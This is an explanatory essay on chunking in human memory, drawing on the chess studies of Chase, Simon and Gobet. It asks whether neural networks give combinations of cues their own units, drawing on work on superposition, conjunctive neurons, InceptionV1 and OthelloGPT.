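# Whether neural networks represent combinations of cues as single units, and how to test for it

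## What a chunk is and what it would be inside a neural network

A chunk, in cognitive psychology, is a combination of elements that a person stores and uses as one item. A fluent reader recognises a common word without going through its letters, and a strong chess player sees a familiar pawn chain as one thing. Artificial neural networks are programs whose behaviour depends on large numbers of numerical weights, which training adjusts. They also process the same combinations repeatedly, such as word fragments in the same order or parts that appear together in the same kind of picture. The elements of a combination, called cues here, can be colours, word fragments or chess pieces on particular squares. A network might learn to represent a combination of cues as a single unit, which would be a chunk, or it might only represent each cue separately.

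### Chunks in human memory

In *The Magical Number Seven* (1956), the psychologist George Miller concluded that immediate memory holds a roughly constant number of items, which he called chunks, nearly regardless of how much information each contains. He based this on the span of immediate memory, the longest list a person can repeat back after hearing it once. People recall about seven decimal digits, each carrying about 3.3 bits (one bit is the information in a single yes-or-no choice), for a total of about 23 bits. If memory were limited to that much information, people could recall only two or three words drawn from a list of a thousand, because each word carries about 10 bits. But in an experiment by Hayes, the span was about nine for binary digits and still about five for words, a far smaller drop than a fixed information limit would produce.

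If so, a person can remember more by packing more into each item. Miller reports a demonstration by Sidney Smith, who trained himself to rename groups of binary digits, so that 101 became 5 and 000 became 0. Smith could recall 12 octal digits (digits in base 8). With groups of three he recalled 36 binary digits, exactly what 12 chunks of three would hold, but with groups of four or five he recalled only about 40. Miller also noted that a span of five words could equally be recorded as a span of fifteen phonemes, since each word had about three. Intuitively, people were recalling words, but the recall score alone doesn't show whether the units were words or phonemes.

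Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, looked for a measurement that would. They started from the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot's finding that chess masters do not consider more moves than weaker players but can rebuild a position almost perfectly after seeing it for five seconds. Chase and Simon tested a master, a Class A player (a good amateur) and a beginner. Each looked at a board for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory. The boards included middle-game positions with 24 to 26 pieces, endgames with 12 to 15, and boards made by randomly shuffling the pieces of real positions.

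On positions from real middle games, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly at the first attempt, the Class A player about eight and the beginner about four. On the shuffled boards the differences between the players vanished, and all three did worse than the beginner had done on real positions, so the master's advantage did not simply come from a bigger memory. Remembering whole games did not explain it either, because in a further set of nine positions he recognised four within a second and recalled those hardly better than the rest (83% of pieces against 79%). The units that helped him must therefore have been smaller than the whole board.

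Chase and Simon used timing to find where one chunk ended and the next began. In a companion task, players copied a board they could glance at as often as they liked. Pieces placed after a single glance were seldom more than two seconds apart, while a new glance took about three seconds on average. Chase and Simon then applied the two-second cutoff to the memory task. To check the cutoff, they recorded whether each two pieces placed in succession attacked or defended one another, stood on adjacent squares, or shared a colour or type.

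The two-second cutoff held up well, since longer pauses fell mostly between pieces with few or no chess relations. Adjacent pieces of the same colour and type with no defence between them are nearly always pawns side by side. They made up 21.6% of the pairs that players placed within two seconds of each other, 1.3% of the pairs placed after a longer pause, and about 1% of all possible pairs on the boards. Pairs with no relation at all made up 3.1% of those placed within two seconds, 25.8% of those placed after a longer pause, and 32% of all possible pairs.

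Chase and Simon proposed that short-term memory holds a label for a chunk rather than the chunk's elements. A chess player can use the label to retrieve the elements from long-term memory one at a time, taking a few hundred milliseconds for each. This part of the theory matters most for networks because the label exists in addition to the elements.

Chase and Simon assumed that short-term memory has a fixed number of places, so they predicted that better players would recall larger chunks but no more of them. The master's chunks were larger (the first one in a middle game averaged 3.8 pieces, against 2.6 and 2.4 for the two weaker players), but he also recalled more of them, 7.7 per position against 5.7 and 5.3. Chase and Simon thought he might have grouped his chunks into bigger wholes, or filled in the last pieces with informed guesses that their scoring missed.

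The 1973 study had only one master, which limited what it could show. *Expert Chess Memory* (Gobet and Simon, 1998) repeated the work with 26 players on a computer, where they had to select each piece separately with a mouse and could not pick up several at once. After a correction for mouse movement time, 79.5% of the intervals within a glance were under two seconds, compared with 1.1% of those between glances. The masters in this study also placed much larger chunks than the 1973 master had.

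They explain the larger chunks with *template theory*. A chunk that comes up often in a master's practice grows into a template, which is a stored pattern with slots. A template takes long practice to build, but the player can then fill its slots within seconds with details of the current position. A template is therefore partly fixed and partly open, which makes it more than a list of pieces under one label.

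Critics have objected to using pauses to identify chunks, because a single cut-off time cannot reveal chunks that overlap or nest. Recall also slows towards the end of any list, so pieces recalled late may look like small chunks only because of the slowdown. Gobet and Simon grant that these problems are serious when the aim is to identify the exact chunks in one position. The problems affect averages over many pairs of pieces less, and a different method, in which players draw lines around the groups they see, gave chunks of similar size.

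The meta-analysis *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* starts from evidence that strong chess players keep a reliable memory advantage even on random positions. The advantage is slight, and the Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo* attributes it to small meaningful groups that survive the shuffling by chance. Randomising an input therefore removes most familiar combinations but leaves a few.

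The word has since acquired several meanings, which Gobet, Lloyd-Kelly and Lane (2016) try to sort out in *What's in a Name?*. They separate deliberate chunking, such as Smith's renaming of digits, from automatic chunking, which builds up with experience and without intention. Automatic chunking is the closer parallel to a network in training. They also repeat a 2001 definition by Gobet and others, in which a chunk is a collection of elements with strong associations to one another and weak associations to the elements of other chunks.

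That definition is useful, but it doesn't say whether anything represents the whole set of elements, which is the question about networks. Elements can be strongly associated without a separate unit that stands for all of them, just as two lamps on one switch always light together without a third lamp for "both". Chase and Simon's label, which Gobet and colleagues describe as a pointer to an item in long-term memory, does stand for the whole set. Computer models of human chunking include such a label by design. For example, *Automatic Adaptation to Concept Complexity and Subjective Natural Concepts* (Bennett and Gobet, 2025) presents CogAct as a descendant of the chess work. CogAct learns categories in literature, chess and music through chunking mechanisms that its designers specified. Nobody specifies such a mechanism for an ordinary neural network, so researchers have to look for any chunks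 that its training produces.

### Features, directions and superposition

A network processes an input in layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers called the activation. The list has one number per neuron, so a layer with 4,000 neurons produces a vector with 4,000 dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations, for instance that a text mentions a dog. A network can represent a feature with a single neuron or along a *direction*, which is a particular pattern across many neurons.

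Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the subject, write the standard model as a weighted sum:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ

Here h is the activation, w₁ is the direction of feature 1, and f₁ is how strongly feature 1 is present (zero if it is absent). We read a feature back by measuring how far h extends along its direction.

Features are easy to read back when their directions are at right angles, because then no feature disturbs any other. But a space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. A network that represents more features than that has to let some directions overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, meaning that a readout along one direction also picks up a bit of the features whose directions overlap with it. Shi and colleagues count overlap as superposition only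 if some decoder can still recover each feature to a stated accuracy.

A small example shows why superposition can work. Three features can be represented in two dimensions by directions 120 degrees apart. If only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, the readouts are 1 for feature 1 and −0.5 for each of the others. Many networks replace negative values with zero, which makes these readouts exactly right. If features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, each has a readout of 0.5, so both are still detectable, but at half strength. If all three are present at strength 1, the vectors cancel and every readout is zero. Superposition therefore suits sparse features, meaning features that are each absent from most inputs.

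Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, uses "superposition" to mean the additive combination of concepts, rather than the crowding of directions that occurs when there are more features than dimensions. He defines the activation as a sum of terms that each depend on only one concept, plus a term for everything else about the input. This definition does not require more features than dimensions; two concepts on perpendicular directions qualify. His formula captures well what it means for a network to store things additively, but "additive code" is a safer name for this, since it leaves "superposition" for the crowding of directions.

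### Three ways to store a pair of cues

Take two cues, A and B, with directions a and b. Let α be 1 when A is present and 0 otherwise, and define β the same way for B. There are three simple hypotheses about the activation h.

- **Additive code:** h = αa + βb. When both cues are present the activation is a + b and nothing more.
- **Additive code plus a conjunctive unit:** h = αa + βb + αβc. The product αβ is 1 only when both cues are present, so a further direction c comes in for the pair. The activation is a + b + c.
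- **Replacement:** h = α(1 − β)a + β(1 − α)b + αβc. Each cue has its direction when it occurs without the other. When they occur together, c takes the place of both.

If a, b and c each have a perpendicular direction in a three-dimensional space, the pair of a and b is represented as (1, 1, 0) under an additive code, (1, 1, 1) with a conjunctive unit, and (0, 0, 1) under replacement. The label theory of human short-term memory is closest to replacement because, according to the theory, Chase and Simon's chess master kept a label in mind rather than the pieces.

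Replacement has the same algebraic form as the other two. Its formula multiplies out to αa + βb + αβ(c − a − b), which is an additive code plus a term for the pair that also cancels the parts. The amount of cancellation can vary continuously. A network could subtract a third of a and b, or nearly all of them, and real cases may well fall somewhere between no cancellation and full replacement. The term that multiplies αβ, c − a − b, is the interaction term, the part of the response to a combination that the separate effects of its cues do not account for. It is zero under an additive code.

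A network can store chunks in superposition, as directions that overlap with those of other features. In the weighted sum of Shi and colleagues, a feature may be any interpretable property of the input, including "A and B are both present". That feature can have its own direction c, which can overlap with other directions. Networks that learn chunks in quantity would probably have to store them this way, because many networks have layers only a few thousand neurons wide, and Gobet and Simon cite an estimate that chess expertise takes between 10,000 and 100,000 chunks (a critic thought 2,500 might be enough). Evidence can decide whether a network uses an additive code over the cues or a conjunctive unit, whatever the direction of that unit.

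Overlap makes a conjunctive unit harder to recognise. Suppose there are only two dimensions, with a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (0.7, 0.7). The pair then produces (1.7, 1.7), which someone who doesn't know about c will read as A and B, both strongly present. The extra 0.7 in each dimension reveals the unit if the cues always have strength 1, but it may not if their strength varies from input to input. Miller had the same problem with words and phonemes.

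A second confusion is mistaking a polysemantic neuron for one that represents a combination. Many neurons in trained networks are *polysemantic*, which means that they respond to several features, often unrelated ones such as French text and dogs. Either feature alone can activate such a neuron, whereas a conjunctive neuron requires both cues together. Shi and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition, when perpendicular feature directions are rotated away from the axes of the neurons.

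Let a = (0.7, 0.7) and b = (0.7, −0.7), which are perpendicular. The first neuron in this layer has the value 0.7 for A alone, 0.7 for B alone and 1.4 for both. Suppose a neuron in the next layer takes that value, subtracts 1 and replaces any negative result with zero. Its value is 0 for A alone, 0 for B alone and 0.4 for both. Only this second neuron is conjunctive, but both neurons respond most strongly to the pair. We therefore can't distinguish them from a list of the inputs that excite each neuron most, which is a common way to find out what a neuron does. To distinguish them, we have to show the network each cue by itself.

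### Four criteria for a chunk

From all this come four things to look for, and they are not equally demanding.

*The combination adds something that its parts do not.* In the notation above, the interaction term is not zero. This is necessary for a conjunctive unit but far from sufficient. Many networks rescale their activations to a standard length. Rescaling (1, 1) to length 1 gives (0.7, 0.7), so each cue is represented more weakly when the two appear together than when it appears alone. The response to the pair is then no longer the sum of the responses to the parts, even though no unit represents the pair.

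*The unit does not respond to the parts alone.* Some neuron or direction responds to A and B together but stays at or near zero when only one is present. This rules out the polysemantic neuron, and it also rules out rescaling, which produces no new direction. Testing for this requires inputs in which each cue occurs without the other, and natural text may not supply them for a rare name whose fragments hardly ever appear apart.

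*The network uses the unit as one item.* An experimenter may be able to read a feature from an activation even if nothing later in the network depends on it. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a scale from mere presence in an activation to an explanation of the computation. For claims near the top, they require an intervention and a measurement of how behaviour changes. For a chunk, the intervention would be to ablate (remove) c and leave a and b in place. If the network then handles the pair as two unrelated cues, but still handles each cue alone as before, it was relying on c.

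*The parts become less accessible.* Only full or partial replacement predicts this, and how accessible a part is depends on how the readout was trained. Under full replacement, c occurs only when A and B are both present, so a readout that has learned what c stands for can infer A from it. If the readout has learned to detect A only from inputs without B, it will miss A when the two are combined. A test of this criterion therefore has to train its readout on inputs without the combination. Human chunks are a little similar, in that a chess master who holds a label for a group of pieces can still place every pawn, but on Chase and Simon's account has to retrieve the pawns first. Rescaling complicates this test too, because it weakens both parts whether or not there is a chunk.

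| Criterion | Additive code (a + b) | Additive code plus conjunctive unit (a + b + c) | Replacement (c alone) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The combination adds something | No | Yes | Yes |
| A unit is silent for the parts alone | No such unit | Yes | Yes |
| The network uses the unit as one item | No unit to use | Possible; ablating c decides | Yes, if it uses the pair at all |
| The parts become less accessible | No | No | Yes |

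The answers can differ between layers of the same network. In the example above, one layer had an additive code and the next had a conjunctive neuron. A plain sum can lose the information about which cue belongs with which when several objects are present, so conjunctive units would be useful somewhere in the network. But a negative result at one layer is little evidence about later layers. If no sum of separate reactions to A and B could produce the network's output when they appear together, the network must have combined them at some point, if only in its final step.

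## When theory expects a network to give a combination its own unit

An additive code is enough for many decisions about combinations. If cues A and B have perpendicular directions and strength 1, the sum of their readouts is the number of cues present (0, 1 or 2). A neuron in the next layer that responds only to sums above 1.5 therefore detects "A and B". If that neuron is the network's output, no hidden layer needs a conjunctive unit.

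With a threshold of 0.5, the neuron detects "A or B". With three cues and a threshold of 1.5, it detects "at least two of the three". These rules depend on each cue having a steady strength, since an A of strength 1.6 would pass the 1.5 threshold without B.

When the cues are in superposition, interference makes the sums less exact. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many dimensions a layer needs in that case. Its model has m cues with random directions, k of them present at a time, and one threshold neuron for every pair of cues, all reading the same activation. When log k is negligible compared with log m, a threshold of 1.5 requires about 8k log m dimensions for all the neurons to be almost certainly right at once. It requires 16k log m for the average number of errors to approach zero, because the neurons share their readings and one unlucky case can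 make many of them wrong together. Raising the threshold towards 2 reduces these figures to 2k log m and 4k log m, because it widens the margin for pairs with only one cue present, which far outnumber complete pairs.

In these formulas, going from a thousand cues to a million only doubles the number of dimensions. The number of threshold neurons grows much faster, because there is one for each pair.

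### What a sum cannot express

A neuron that only adds weighted cues and applies a threshold cannot compute some rules. The simplest is exclusive-or, meaning "A or B but not both". Suppose the neuron gives A the weight u and B the weight v, and responds when the total weight of the cues present is above a threshold t. It must stay off when neither cue is present, so t cannot be negative. It must respond to each cue alone, so u and v are both greater than t. Their sum is then also greater than t, so the neuron responds to the pair too. If α and β are 1 when A and B are present and 0 otherwise, a conjunctive unit can supply αβ. The neuron can then compute α + β − 2αβ, which is 1 for either cue alone and 0 otherwise.

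A sum also can't represent which cue belongs with which. If an image contains a red square and a blue circle, an additive code over colours and shapes gives red + square + blue + circle. A blue square and a red circle give the same four vectors and therefore the same activation, so no later computation can distinguish the two images. This is the *binding problem*. It is worse than exclusive-or, which later layers can compute from an additive code because the activation still differs between the four cases.

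Conjunctive units for "red square" and "blue circle" remove the ambiguity. More specific cues, such as "red on the left" and "square on the left", also remove it, though each already combines a property with a place. Whether the ambiguity arises therefore depends on the network's cues. If each cue is a particular chess piece on a particular square, the sum of the cues still specifies which piece is on which square.

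### The cost of a unit for every combination

A set of 1,000 cues has 499,500 pairs and 166,167,000 triples. Many layers have only a few thousand neurons, so they cannot give each pair or triple its own neuron.

A layer can represent many more sparse features than it has neurons by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) points out that representing m′ features this way takes a number of neurons proportional to log m′. But the network also has to compute each combination from its cues, which takes a nonlinear step such as a threshold, and a layer has only one such step per neuron. In *computation in superposition*, many combinations share the same neurons for this step.

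Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni first posed the problem for pairwise ANDs, where the aim is to make "A and B" readable for every pair of cues. The obvious solution has one conjunctive neuron per pair. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, give a construction that shares neurons instead:

1. Connect each neuron to a random subset of the cues, with weight 1.
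2. At each neuron, add up the cues, subtract 1 and replace a negative result with zero. The neuron is then active only if at least two of its cues are present.
3. To read off "A and B", average all the neurons that have a connection to both A and B.

A numerical example shows why the average works. If each cue connects to each of 10,000 neurons with probability 0.1, then on average two cues share 100 neurons, three share 10 and four share one. When only A and B are present, all 100 of their shared neurons have the value 1, so the average is 1. When only A and C are present, only 10 of those 100 neurons are active, because only 10 are also connected to C, and the average for "A and B" is 0.1. When only C and D are present, it is 0.01. With 1,000 cues, these 10,000 neurons cover all 499,500 pairs, which is about 50 times as many pairs as neurons.

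Each neuron in this layer receives about 100 cues and responds to any of the 4,950 pairs among them, so no single neuron represents "A and B". The conjunctive unit exists only as a direction, the average over 100 neurons, and it still responds slightly to A or B alone.

The construction also needs sparse inputs. If 20 cues were present at once in this example, a typical neuron would receive input from two of them, and the average for "A and B" would be about 1.1 even if neither A nor B were present.

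The number of neurons depends heavily on the exact task. In the table, m is the number of cues, m′ is the number of combinations to compute, and ε is the largest error allowed in a readout. The formulas leave out constant factors, and those marked "about" also leave out powers of log m.

| Task | Neurons per layer |
|---|---|
| One neuron for each pair of cues | m² |
| All pairs, each cue on its own input (Hänni and colleagues) | log⁸ m / ε² |
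| All pairs, cues in superposition (Hänni and colleagues) | about √m / ε² |
| Many layers of pairwise rules, at most s features active (Hänni and colleagues) | about m^(2/3) s² |
| Any chosen list of m′ pairs, lower bound (Adler and Shavit) | √(m′ log m′) |
| Any chosen list of m′ pairs, construction (Adler and Shavit) | √m′ log m′ |
| Representing m′ features without computing them | log m′ |

A network with many layers needs more neurons per layer because small errors grow from one layer to the next, so Hänni and colleagues insert layers that correct them. Their abstract gives the larger figure, m^(2/3), for a single layer as well.

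These formulas describe what happens as m becomes very large, and they can mislead at realistic sizes. Shi and colleagues calculate that log⁸ m is about 25 billion for a million features. One neuron per pair would take about 500 billion neurons, so the saving is far smaller than a power of a logarithm suggests, and a small ε would reduce it further.

Adler and Shavit's lower bound comes from counting. A network design that can compute any ordered list of m′ pairs needs a different setting of its weights for each list. Specifying one list takes about m′ log m′ bits. A layer of n neurons has n² weights, so if each weight carries a fixed number of bits, n must be at least on the order of √(m′ log m′). For a list of 499,500 pairs, this is roughly 3,000 neurons if we set the unknown constant to 1. By the same bound, n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n pairs.

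The smaller figures of Hänni and colleagues don't contradict this, because "all pairs" is one fixed task that takes very few bits to specify. Chunks are closer to an arbitrary list, because experience rather than a short rule determines which combinations are familiar. Gobet and Simon cite a range of up to 100,000 chunks for a chess expert. By the same rough formula, 100,000 pairs would take about 1,300 neurons, though many chess chunks contain more than two pieces. Capacity alone therefore doesn't rule out a layer of ordinary width holding an expert's chunks.

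Hänni and colleagues prove that a wide enough layer with random weights makes every pairwise AND readable along some direction. They suggest this might be why probes can find exclusive-or combinations of arbitrary concepts in language models. So being able to read a combination from a network is weak evidence that training produced it, and even weaker evidence that the network uses it.

### What training produces

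Adler and Shavit's own construction assigns neurons to combinations rather than to cues. Each pair on the list gets a random set of neurons, called its channel, and both cues connect to every neuron in it. Each of these neurons adds the two cues and subtracts 1. Channels can overlap, but no two can share many neurons. The method works best when each cue appears in few combinations, at most the fourth root of m′, which is 10 for a list of 10,000 pairs. For cues that appear in many combinations, it is better to give each cue a random set of neurons, as in the construction above.

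In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) looked for such channels in trained networks and called the scheme *feature channel coding*. They trained a network with 16 inputs, a hidden layer of 16 neurons and one output on formulas made of eight clauses. Each clause was an AND of two cues, each cue belonged to exactly one clause, and the formula was true if any clause was true. The training set had 30,000 random inputs, each with two to six cues present.

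In one network, cues 3 and 11 formed a clause, and both had positive weights on neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15. Cues 9 and 13 formed another clause, and both had positive weights on neurons 0, 6, 8 and 14. The neurons were polysemantic. Neuron 4, for example, responded to four different clauses. Cues 3 and 4 belonged to different clauses, but when both were present, they activated neurons 0 and 4 together and produced a weak false signal. Neuron 3 also responded to this pair, and its negative weight on the output offset the false signal.

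Adler and colleagues can read the clauses off the weights without running the network on any input. In the neurons that count towards "true", two cues of the same clause have almost identical weights. A cruder method takes the absolute value of every first-layer weight and matches each cue with the cue whose weights correlate most closely with its own. This method recovered the whole formula almost every time when the network had enough training data to learn the formula well.

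The hidden layer had twice as many neurons as there were clauses, so each clause could have had its own neuron. Adler and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that training doesn't find this solution because there are vastly more ways to solve the task with overlapping channels.

The setting was favourable in two ways. The matching method assumes that every cue has exactly one partner, which we couldn't assume for a language model. The output also only needs to reflect whether some clause is true, so the task doesn't reward the network for distinguishing one true clause from another. A chunk in the full sense would have to support different responses to different combinations.

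Longer clauses were much harder. Adler and colleagues trained networks with 32 inputs and 16, 32 or 64 hidden neurons on clauses of four cues, and errors began when there were about as many clauses as neurons. By then, each clause had on average fewer than two neurons with positive weights for all four of its cues. The limited number of positive weights explains this. With 32 inputs, 32 neurons and 32 clauses, about half the neurons count towards "true" and about half of their weights are positive. This leaves 256 positive weights, enough for 64 sets of four, or two per clause. The networks had no other method for handling more clauses. They handled far fewer than n²/log n combinations and, as Adler and colleagues acknowledge, didn't really compute in superposition.

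*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) found a different circuit after training networks on a different task, which was to output all pairwise ANDs of 100 cues, usually with 1,000 neurons and three cues present at a time. Every neuron ended up with a substantial weight on every cue, and each weight was close to one of two values, typically 0.1 for three quarters of the cues and −0.25 for the rest. A neuron with a weight of 0.1 on both A and B is not conjunctive, since with a bias of 0.05 its value is 0.15 for either cue alone and 0.25 for both. But for any pair, there are also neurons with two negative weights and neurons with one weight of each kind. If the readout adds the neurons whose two weights are equal and subtracts those whose weights differ, the responses to the single cues cancel, leaving a signal for "A and B".

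Newgas found that the networks did not form separate circuits or give any pair its own neuron, even when there were as many neurons as pairs. The extra neurons made the readouts more accurate. When neurons were scarce and 10 or more of the 100 cues were present, some networks learned a purely additive solution, in which the readout for a pair rose by about 0.4 for each of its cues that was present. A network may therefore fall back on an additive code when it has too few neurons for the number of cues present.

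The training objective also matters. *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) is about networks with fewer neurons than features, where each feature needs its own nonlinear function. As Shi and colleagues describe the results, networks trained on the usual squared error computed half of the features and ignored the rest. Training on the fourth power of the error, which penalises one large mistake much more than several small ones, produced a shared code in which each feature used five to seven of the 50 neurons. In an earlier version of the experiment, the apparent advantage of sharing under squared error disappeared once the target no longer mixed the features. None of these tasks involves combinations of cues, but they suggest that a network will leave out the rarer or less important combinations if its objective penalises a few large errors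 only lightly.

### Cues that often occur together

The constructions above treat cues as independent, but people form chunks from cues that keep occurring together. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied how such correlations affect superposition. They used 10,000 common words as cues and recorded which ones occurred in each of about 1.6 million Wikipedia passages. They then trained a network to compress each list of words into a few hundred dimensions and reconstruct it.

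In this network, words that often occur together got directions that overlapped positively, so each helped to rebuild the other. The usual account of superposition instead treats overlap as a nuisance that training keeps small. "December" helped to rebuild "Christmas", and the twelve months lay on a circle in calendar order. The network could hardly recover "Beatles" when it was the only word present. It did much better in real text, where the other words improved the result for 81% of the passages that contained "Beatles".

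This arrangement was strongest when the network had few dimensions. Words clustered by meaning more clearly in 200 dimensions than in 800, but the clear clusters returned in 800 dimensions when training also penalised large weights. Sharing a few common directions requires smaller weights than keeping every word separate.

Frequent co-occurrence can therefore produce the strong associations in the definition that Gobet and colleagues repeat, without any unit for the whole. But the experiment is not a fair test of whether co-occurrence leads to conjunctive units, because the network of Prieto and colleagues could not form them. Its activation is by design the sum of the vectors of the words present, so the interaction term is always zero.

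Their result still matters for anyone measuring combinations, because addition along overlapping directions can look like a unit for the combination. For example, a readout for "Beatles" rises when the names of the band members are present too.

### When a conjunctive unit is worth having

Frequent combinations are more likely to get their own unit, but only up to a point. If A and B always occur together, then α, β and αβ are always equal, and a + b, a + b + c and c are three choices of one direction. Whichever is chosen, the activation has a unit for the combination and no separate parts to compare it with.

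Consider a readout that must produce 1 for "A and B" and 0 otherwise, using a weighted sum of the cues plus a constant, with no threshold. Suppose each cue is present in 10% of inputs. The table shows the mean squared error of the best such readout. A perfect conjunctive unit would reduce this error to zero.

| Inputs that contain both cues | Error without a conjunctive unit |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 |
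| 1% (what chance would give) | 0.008 |
| 5% | 0.016 |
| 9% | 0.005 |
| 10% (the cues never occur apart) | 0 |

Giving a combination its own unit helps most when the combination is common but each cue also often occurs without the other. Very rare combinations contribute little error, so training creates little pressure to represent them.

The task must also require the combination. If only one later neuron uses "A and B", it can detect the combination by applying its own threshold to an additive code, as in the first example. A conjunctive unit in an earlier layer is more useful when many later neurons use the combination as an input, or when the task depends on exclusive-or or on which cue belongs with which. There is also more reason to expect such a unit when the combination requires a different response from its parts, as with "hot dog".

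Finally, the layer needs enough room for the combinations it computes, and few cues should be present at a time. Newgas's networks found additive solutions when the layer lacked room and many cues were present at once. A layer with ample room could give each combination its own neuron, but neither Newgas's networks nor those of Adler and colleagues used spare neurons that way. On this evidence, the conjunctive unit predicted by theory is usually a direction across many shared neurons, so a search through single neurons could miss it.

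## Single neurons that respond to combinations in image and board-game networks

InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, has a car-detecting neuron that looks very much like a conjunctive unit. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe how the network builds it. InceptionV1 is convolutional, so it applies each neuron to one small patch of the image after another. The car neuron, in a mid-to-late layer, combines features from earlier layers to detect windows at the top of its patch and wheels at the bottom.

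The positions matter because a neuron that responded to windows and wheels anywhere in its patch would respond just as strongly to a car with its wheels on the roof. Here each cue is a part in a particular place, such as "wheels at the bottom", so the neuron can detect the arrangement by adding its cues.

It is hard to tell whether a car-detecting neuron needs both windows and wheels to respond, because that depends on its threshold. Photographs hardly help, since nearly every photographed car has both.

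Olah and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence for a simpler neuron in the same network, one that detects curves. These include the photographs that excite it most, images optimised to excite it, the weights that feed it, and drawings made to test it. The drawings showed that the neuron hardly responds to straight lines or sharp corners. An equivalent test for the car neuron would use pictures of windows without wheels and wheels without windows. Olah and colleagues' evidence for the car neuron is its wiring, which shows what excites it but doesn't by itself show that every part is necessary.

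In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect other things, especially dogs, and no neuron is devoted to cars. Olah and colleagues see this as a way to save neurons, which works as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

In the notation used earlier, the combination has a direction c in both layers. In the first, c lies along a single neuron, and in the second it is in superposition with the dog features. Someone who examined only the second layer would find dog detectors that unexpectedly respond to cars, and might conclude that the network has no unit for cars. The network has a clean car neuron before it mixes cars with other features, so the mixed neurons did not arise from a failure to separate cars from dogs.

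InceptionV1 also distinguishes arrangements of the same parts. Over three layers, it has separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing dog heads, and each pathway inhibits the other. A later neuron responds to a head facing either direction. Neurons for a head with a neck respond to the head only when it is on the correct side of the neck. Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised by this, because the network could have responded to a jumble of eyes, fur and snout. They add that the parts of a head also influence the later detectors by more direct routes. The final response therefore probably combines contributions from the whole head and its parts.

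### Describing a neuron with a logical formula

Olah and colleagues worked out by hand what each neuron does. Mu and Andreas, in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020), automated this with a search for the logical formula that best matches a neuron's behaviour. They applied the search to the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a network trained to recognise scenes. Their test images had labels for every pixel, drawn from 1,105 concepts such as "street", "flower", "headboard" and "pink".

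The method has three steps:

1. Mark the pixels where the neuron's activation is in its top 0.5% over all images. These make up its active region.
2. Score each concept by its overlap with that region, which is the number of pixels in both divided by the number in at least one. A perfect match scores 1.
3. Combine the best concepts with others using AND, OR and NOT, keep the ten formulas with the highest scores, and repeat up to a maximum length.

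In Mu and Andreas's example of the search, "water" scores 0.14, "water OR river" scores 0.15 and "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" scores 0.16. The gain was larger for a neuron whose best single label, "bullring", scored 0.05. A formula of ten concepts scored 0.17 and showed that the neuron detects sports fields in general, except football fields. Across all neurons, the average score rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with ten, and longer formulas added little. Even the improved average is low, so most of a typical neuron's behaviour remained unexplained.

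A longer formula can score better even when the neuron does not represent a combination. Suppose a neuron is active on 100 pixels, half of them on cats and half on cars, and the images contain 100 cat pixels and 100 car pixels. "Cat" alone scores 50/150, or 0.33, while "cat OR car" scores 100/200, or 0.5. The longer formula fits better because the neuron is polysemantic. Describing a neuron that represents a chunk would require a formula with AND, which holds only where all the cues are present.

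Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons with their ten-concept formulas and judged that 31% were polysemantic. The other 69% (88 neurons) had a coherent meaning, which took three forms:

- Fifty responded to related things, as in "skyscraper OR lighthouse OR water tower".
- Twenty-eight responded to things that look alike but have unrelated names. "Cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" describes a neuron for vertical rails, which had no label of their own.
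- Ten responded to a narrower version of a concept, as in "attic AND NOT floor AND NOT bed".

The first two groups are mostly alternatives, and the third needs one cue to be present and others absent. None of the three is the kind of combination the car neuron detects, but the method could hardly have found one, because its AND requires both concepts to cover the same pixel, and a pixel on a wheel is not also on a window. The formulas can combine an object with its colour or with the scene around it, but they can't express windows above wheels. Mu and Andreas left relations such as "above" and "below" for later work.

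The 0.5% cutoff can also cause the opposite error, making a neuron that adds two cues look like one that requires both. Suppose a neuron's activation is 1 when either cue is present alone and 2 when both are, and both are present on 0.5% of pixels. The cutoff then keeps only the pixels with both cues, so the formula "A AND B" gets a perfect score even though either cue alone excites the neuron. So even a formula with AND needs to be checked against the neuron's weaker activations.

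Mu and Andreas also applied the search to a language network that decides whether one sentence follows from another. The concepts were properties of the whole sentence pair, so AND could combine words in different places. The cutoff was zero, which avoids the problem just described. One neuron was active mainly when the first sentence contained "man" and the second did not, and it pushed the network towards the answer "contradiction". This is a real combination of two conditions, but the formula also included "eating" and "dancing" as alternatives, and its overlap score was only 0.12.

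### Rules in a network that plays Othello

Board games make it much easier to list the cues and find out which combinations matter. Othello players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. OthelloGPT is a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with eight layers and 25 million parameters. It learned to predict which moves are legal next by training on lists of random legal moves. Its input doesn't include the board, but probes can read the state of each square from its activations.

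OthelloGPT appears to compute the state of the board using many separate rules, some of them in single neurons. In 2024, researchers traced one such neuron in the second layer. If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, the neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. An earlier neuron enforces part of this condition by suppressing the second-layer neuron when B4 is empty. The rule applies only to these squares, so the same pattern elsewhere on the board needs a different mechanism. The rule is also unreliable, because the neuron's output does not depend on whose discs are on B4 and C4, but later layers usually correct its errors.

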